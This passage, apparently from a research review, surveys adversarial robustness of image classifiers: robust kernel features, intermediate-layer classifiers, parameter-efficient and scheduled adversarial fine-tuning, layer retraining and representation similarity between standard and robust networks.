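Each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is a classifier on its own, and they sum to the whole prediction. A feature's usefulness here is its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness is its accuracy after a one-step gradient attack on that feature alone. Ilyas and colleagues used correlation with the label instead of accuracy, but the idea is the same.

For handwritten digits, and for cars and planes from CIFAR-10, many features were useful but brittle. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. The fourth feature seemed to capture an image's dominant colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. Gradient descent fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, so such a network learns mostly robust features early and then adds brittle ones that raise its clean accuracy.

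Tsilivis and Kempe study the order in which a network uses the features of a fixed kernel, whereas in Loo and colleagues' ResNet-18 the kernel itself changes. This order therefore doesn't contradict Loo and colleagues' account, in which the early features are the brittle ones. Attack results also differ between the two settings. Perturbations that Tsilivis and Kempe computed from the kernel, without access to the trained weights, eventually reduced the accuracy of wide two-layer networks to 0%. In Loo and colleagues' experiments, perturbations computed from an untrained ResNet's kernel did not transfer to the trained network at all.

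#### Keeping only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether keeping only a standard model's most robust features would make it robust. They ranked the features by robustness and built a series of classifiers, starting with the top few features and adding more in order. For cars and planes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at a particular number of features. With all ten digits, every classifier that performed reasonably well lost its robustness. They conclude that a standard model's robust features alone are probably insufficient and that some form of adversarial training is needed.

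Their test could miss robust combinations of features. It scores each feature separately, so it would discard two brittle features whose sum is robust. It also combines the remaining features by a formula fitted to clean images, whereas adversarial training would optimize the combination to withstand an attack. The experiment therefore shows that deleting brittle features is a poor way to obtain a robust classifier, but it leaves open whether the kernel's features contain enough robust information for a better method to use.

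The paper also includes a small study of linearised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a network with six convolutional layers on attacked images for 0, 25 or 50 epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation and continued adversarial training on the approximation. Training did not collapse, but it stagnated compared with training the full network, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they made the replacement.

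This is the closest parallel to the 76% experiment, and its outcome is much less favourable. But none of its three starting networks was a standard network, since two had already been trained on attacked images and the third was untrained. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes Loo and colleagues' result. It does show that adversarial training on fixed tangent features doesn't necessarily beat ordinary training.

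### Classifiers on earlier layers

Reading an earlier layer directly is simpler than using 11 million gradients, and that layer may still hold robust information that the penultimate features have lost. But the first few layers may lose little of what the image contains, so a positive result is interesting only if a simple classifier on an early layer is both accurate and robust.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the examples or class averages closest to it in feature space, can be remarkably accurate and robust on features from both standard and adversarially trained networks. The paper concludes that early layers preserve robustness in both kinds of network, but that robustness fades quickly from layer to layer in standard ones.

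A plausible reason for this is that the effect of an attack grows gradually through the network. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 limits the change to a Euclidean length of 1.74 over 3,072 values. If each layer of a standard network stretches the harmful part of that change a little further, the displacement can be small in early layers and very large by the last. Adversarial training penalises this growth.

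How strongly the finding supports the presence of robust information in early layers depends on which classifier the attack targeted. A perturbation that pushes the final features towards another class need not do the same to the early features. A classifier on an early layer could therefore withstand an attack on the network's output but fail under an attack designed for that classifier. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also use a non-differentiable rule to choose a class, so an attacker needs a smooth substitute to attack them well. Without such an attack, the finding is a reason to test early layers, but it is weaker evidence than a robust linear head would be.

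In the same paper, standard adversarial training produced strong neural collapse on both clean and attacked images, while TRADES produced none. A network can therefore be robust with or without collapse, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that collapse does not explain why linear heads fail.

#### What happened when a defence relied on intermediate layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, the 2024 defence described earlier, found that classifiers on intermediate layers often stay correct when an attack fools the network's final output, and combined these classifiers into one prediction. This seemed to imply that a network's middle layers hold robust information that the last layer does not use.

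The retest by Zhang and colleagues undermines this inference, because their strongest attack left the combined classifier barely more robust than one that always gives the same answer. The intermediate classifiers had resisted attacks aimed at a different output, but an attacker could find a single perturbation that fooled most of them at once.

The result does not prove that intermediate layers contain no robust information, because the classifiers were not trained to withstand a strong attack on the whole ensemble. The network was also trained jointly with the classifiers, so even a successful defence would have shown little about standard networks.

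LAFEAT, an attack presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, trains classifiers on the hidden layers of networks built to resist attack, then uses the gradients of those classifiers to find perturbations that are better at changing the final output. The paper reports that hidden features in some of these networks are surprisingly easy to attack. Reading from an earlier layer is therefore not necessarily safer, at least with a simple classifier. But these networks were trained directly to keep their final output stable, and the layers of a standard network could behave differently.

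#### Linear heads on intermediate layers

In the experiments described earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues put linear heads on intermediate layers of standard diffusion models, and Mousavi and colleagues did the same with standard speech models. Both groups attacked the complete classifier, and robust accuracy stayed below 8% in both cases. But they trained the heads on clean data, so training did not favor robust features over brittle ones that predict the class slightly better.

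The missing experiment is adversarial linear probing at every depth of a standard network. The network would stay frozen while a separate linear head is trained on each layer, using images attacked through that head, and each head would then be tested with AutoAttack. If early layers hold robust information that later layers lose, robust accuracy should rise above that of always predicting the same class at some depth and then fall. The experiment would take much less computation than fitting 11 million tangent features, and the layers' outputs have no jumps that could keep PGD from finding an attack. If robust accuracy stayed flat across depths, that would show that moving the linear head to an earlier layer is not enough, though non-linear classifiers such as the nearest-neighbour ones might still work.

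## How much of the backbone must change before robustness appears?

On CIFAR-10, a standard backbone comes close to the robustness of full adversarial fine-tuning with added trainable parameters equal to less than 1% of its weights. On datasets with fewer images per class, the same methods often fail completely, partly because of how training starts. Experiments that retrain some layers and freeze others suggest the early layers matter most.

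Hua and colleagues give the widest comparison. Besides the linear heads that had almost no robustness on standard backbones, they adversarially trained larger parts of the same networks at ε = 8/255. Their ViT-B has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a small two-layer network. They compared five methods, all of which also train the head:

- Bias tuning trains only the additive constants. It can shift the level at which a unit responds, but not the weights that determine what the unit responds to.
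- Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds ten trainable vectors to the input of every block, and the attention layers process them alongside the image patches.
- LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Here it changes the matrices that determine what each patch looks for in other patches and what it passes on to them.
- Adapters are small trainable networks inserted into every block, which compress the features eightfold and expand them again.
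- Full fine-tuning trains every weight.

The table gives the standard ViT-B's clean accuracy and its accuracy under ten-step PGD, both in per cent. The weight counts are calculated from the published settings.

| What training changes | Trainable numbers in the backbone | CIFAR-10, clean / PGD | Caltech256, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0 | 52.99 / 0.21 | 53.80 / 0.50 |
| VPT | 92,000 | 68.61 / 31.40 | 36.94 / 9.89 |
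| Biases | 103,000 | 56.30 / 31.19 | 41.07 / 16.07 |
| LoRA | 590,000 | 82.42 / 47.68 | 1.01 / 1.07 |
| Adapters | 1.8 million | 64.19 / 29.13 | 46.24 / 10.94 |
| Everything | 86 million | 87.91 / 50.45 | 52.82 / 25.91 |

On CIFAR-10, tuning only the biases, about 0.1% of the network's parameters, raises robust accuracy from 0.21% to about 31%. The connections between units don't change from clean training, so they must already compute much of what a moderately robust classifier needs. Under attack, the bias-tuned network still classifies 55% of the images it gets right when clean, compared with 57% for the fully fine-tuned network. Its robust accuracy is lower mainly because it classifies far fewer clean images correctly.

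LoRA comes within 3 points of full fine-tuning, so most of the correction that CIFAR-10 requires can be low-rank. Such a correction changes each matrix along only a few directions, though the change along them can still be large. Adapters have three times as many trainable weights as LoRA but are 18 points less robust, so the number of weights matters less than where they act or how well they train. The order is similar on the Swin backbone, with 51.79% for full fine-tuning, 47.67% for LoRA and 33% to 35% for the other three methods. Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on networks that started from robust backbones, so all these figures may be a few points too high.

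Full fine-tuning can replace the standard features, so its success is weaker evidence about them. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, which may be enough to build robust features during fine-tuning. Starting from the robust ViT-B rather than the standard one raises the full fine-tuning result only from 50.45% to 51.62%, although the gain with Swin is 7 points.

### Failed training on Caltech256

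On Caltech256, where Hua and colleagues trained on only 57 images per class, LoRA falls from second place to last. Its accuracy is 1.01% without an attack and 1.07% with one, so its predictions hardly depend on the image. On Swin, LoRA's accuracy is 0.29% without an attack and 0.28% with one, and bias tuning's is 1.44% in both cases. With the CLIP backbone, VPT's accuracy falls to 4.86% under attack, the same as that of the LoRA network that apparently gave every image the same label.

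These rows show that training failed, but they don't show that the features were unusable. If LoRA's added matrices were zero, the network would be a linear head on the frozen backbone, and such a head reached 53.80% clean accuracy. LoRA can therefore represent a far more accurate classifier than the one training produced.

Among the methods that learned something on the standard ViT-B, full fine-tuning is the most robust, at 25.91%. The robust ViT-B reaches 36.68% with full fine-tuning but 48.22% with just a linear head. Changing more of the network therefore helps with a standard backbone but can destroy useful features in a robust one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also found that full fine-tuning was best overall, but that robust pretraining was clearly best when compute was limited.

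### Raising the attack budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues traced many such failures to the first epochs of training. They fine-tuned all the weights of six non-robust backbones on five datasets, for 50 epochs each. In runs with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed at or below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, until about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. The longer this delay, the further final clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning (correlation above 0.9).

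Their remedy is to train on clean images for 12 epochs, raise the budget steadily until epoch 37, and then hold it constant. At epoch t the budget is

ε(t) = ε · min( 1, max( 0, (t − 12)/25 ) )

The next table shows the effect on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, at a final budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size.

| Backbone and training | Aircraft, clean / robust | Caltech256, clean / robust | Cars, clean / robust |
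|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed budget | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Standard, rising budget | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| CLIP, fixed budget | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 |
| CLIP, rising budget | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Robust, fixed budget | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |

The largest change is for CLIP on Cars, where robust accuracy goes from 1.6% to 74.1% with the same starting weights and training images. Full fine-tuning isn't convex, so the path training takes can determine which weights it ends with. Ngnawé and colleagues found that raising the perturbation budget during training led to a similar adversarial loss but a much lower clean loss. The increase has to be gradual, because when they switched directly from clean images to the full budget, accuracy usually collapsed to its starting value and stayed there.

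The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 60 comparisons, but the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 3 of 30 at 8/255. On Caltech256 at 8/255, the standard ViT-B's clean accuracy was 20 points higher with the schedule than in Hua and colleagues' fixed-budget result, but its robust accuracy was only slightly higher, at 26.89% versus 25.91%.

The schedule does change the conclusion about CLIP. Hua and colleagues concluded that CLIP's much larger pretraining set could not replace robust pretraining, partly because full fine-tuning of a CLIP ViT on Caltech256 gave only 5.29% robust accuracy. By raising the perturbation budget during fine-tuning, Ngnawé and colleagues reached 33.70% on the same dataset, evaluated at the same budget. Their CLIP ConvNeXt also beats the robustly pretrained one on Cars, though CLIP was pretrained on far more images.

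Robust pretraining still helps in most cases. On Aircraft, the standard and robust ConvNeXt networks reach the same clean accuracy, but the robust one is 24 points more accurate under attack. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether a rising budget would also make LoRA work, so the failed LoRA results on Caltech256 remain uninformative.

### Training the head first

Hua and colleagues' two-stage procedure, robust linear initialization (RoLI), also changes how training starts, but it needs a robust backbone. It first trains a linear head adversarially, then adversarially fine-tunes some or all of the weights starting from that head instead of a random one. A random head would initially send poor gradients into the backbone, which could damage features that were already robust.

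Their results for the robust Swin backbone, under ten-step PGD at 8/255, were:

| Dataset | Linear head only, clean / PGD | Full fine-tuning from a random head, clean / PGD | Full fine-tuning with RoLI, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
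| CUB200 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.57 |

On average, RoLI raises the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning by 7.7 points and its robust accuracy by 6.2 points. Averaged over full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and bias tuning, the gains are 3.88 points in clean accuracy and 2.44 points in robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the average robust accuracy of full fine-tuning also rises, from 48.3% to 57.0%.

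Two thirds of RoLI's average robustness gain for full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where the second stage had almost no effect. The final network has the same accuracy as the linear head on clean images and under AutoAttack at both 4/255 and 8/255. RoLI helps there because it avoids the damage that fine-tuning from a random head causes. On CUB200, RoLI lowered the PGD accuracy of adapters, LoRA and bias tuning by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

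Starting full fine-tuning from a head that isn't robust can still improve robustness. On Caltech256, a head trained on clean images led to 52.85% robust accuracy, which captured more than half of RoLI's improvement over a random head. On CIFAR-10, the same approach reached 59.34%, barely better than a random head.

### Clean fine-tuning at a very small budget

Fine-tuning on clean images can also produce some robustness if the attack is weak enough and training stops early. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard ViT-B to five datasets with seven methods and measured its robustness throughout training, using PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech256, bias tuning, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10%. The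 researchers suggest that the networks first use their pretrained features and later learn brittle features specific to the new dataset.

The paper summarises each method by plotting clean against robust accuracy for all its checkpoints and measuring the area under the curve formed by the best combinations. Linear probing scores lowest on CIFAR-10, at 0.06, compared with 0.21 for bias tuning. On Caltech256 it scores 0.24, slightly above LoRA and adapters, although the paper says linear probing underperforms on every dataset. If the area starts at zero on both axes, a score of 0.24 requires a checkpoint with at least 24% robust accuracy. A linear head on standard features can therefore have some robustness at 1/255, even though such heads have almost none at 8/255.

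The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It adapts the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues to argue that tuning more weights lets a classifier rely on weaker, more brittle features. The calculation assumes that the pretrained and tuned parts of the score have independent noise, but both parts use the same features. In the example, tuning every weight doubles all the weights, which changes no predictions.

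### Which layers have to change

Hua and colleagues applied each method across the whole backbone, so their results don't show which layers matter. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet. They divided each network into six modules, reset some to random weights, and retrained only those modules on attacked images while keeping the others frozen.

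On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made a standard network robust to 200 steps of PGD, but retraining only the late modules did not. In a ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. In the reverse experiment, retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely affected its clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues, who unfroze robust networks starting with the last layers, had also found that retraining only those layers on clean images did little harm.

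Siddiqui and Breuel's ImageNet results support their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary for robustness, since adversarially retraining everything after the first two modules still gave poor robustness. The results don't support their further conclusion that retraining the early layers is sufficient, because the middle modules also had to change.

Retraining the later modules also helps test whether the early layers of a standard network hold usable robust information, because the retrained modules act as a deep, non-linear classifier on the frozen modules' output. If that classifier stays fragile after adversarial training, a linear head at the same depth is unlikely to do better. But the retrained modules started from random weights and had a fixed budget, and the ImageNet training used one-step attacks, so better training might have extracted more robust information.

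Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the features of clean and attacked images. In a standard ResNet-50, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained one, they overlapped closely. Siddiqui and Breuel take this to mean that attacks on standard networks create unfamiliar features instead of imitating those of another class. Sabour and colleagues showed that attacks can also imitate another image's features, but they designed their attack to do so, whereas an ordinary attack only has to cause an error.

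#### Layer similarity between standard and robust networks

Other studies compare layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, let K hold the similarity of every pair of images in one layer, and let L hold the same for another layer. Then

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) )

where H subtracts the averages and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The value is 1 if the two layers represent the images identically apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

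*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) uses this measure and finds that attacked and clean images have very different representations in standard networks but similar ones in adversarially trained networks, regardless of the learning scheme. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) keeps some weights of a cleanly trained network fixed during adversarial training. The layer similarities of the resulting ResNet-18 fall between those of a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

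*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of it. The first block of the robust networks resembled no layer of standard CLIP. The early blocks of standard CLIP were most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust networks, as if adversarial fine-tuning had moved ordinary feature extraction a few blocks later.

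Low similarity shows that a layer changed, but not that the change made the network robust. To test this, Nie and colleagues replaced parts of standard CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting from the input. On Caltech256, under AutoAttack at 4/255, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%. On a flower dataset, replacing further layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

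They attribute the robustness to two changes. FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies, and the output of its first attention layer barely depends on the image. That attention layer's output for a plain white image had an average similarity of 0.95 to its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

Their defence, R-Adapt, imitates both changes while keeping all the pretrained weights frozen. It blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed pattern to the first attention block. In one version, the researchers optimise this pattern on about 2,000 attacked images. This version averaged 10.8 points more clean accuracy and 4.4 points more robust accuracy than FARE across 16 classification datasets.

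If these results hold, a standard CLIP backbone needs only a small correction near its input. But 80.7% is surprisingly high for CLIP without any training on the dataset. Hua and colleagues' best result under AutoAttack, on the same dataset and at the same budget, was 70.4%, and they used a robust backbone fine-tuned on that dataset. The swap experiment is convincing only if each attack ran through the combined network and not just through standard CLIP. R-Adapt needs the same check, since an attacker who knows about the blur can choose smoother perturbations that pass through it.
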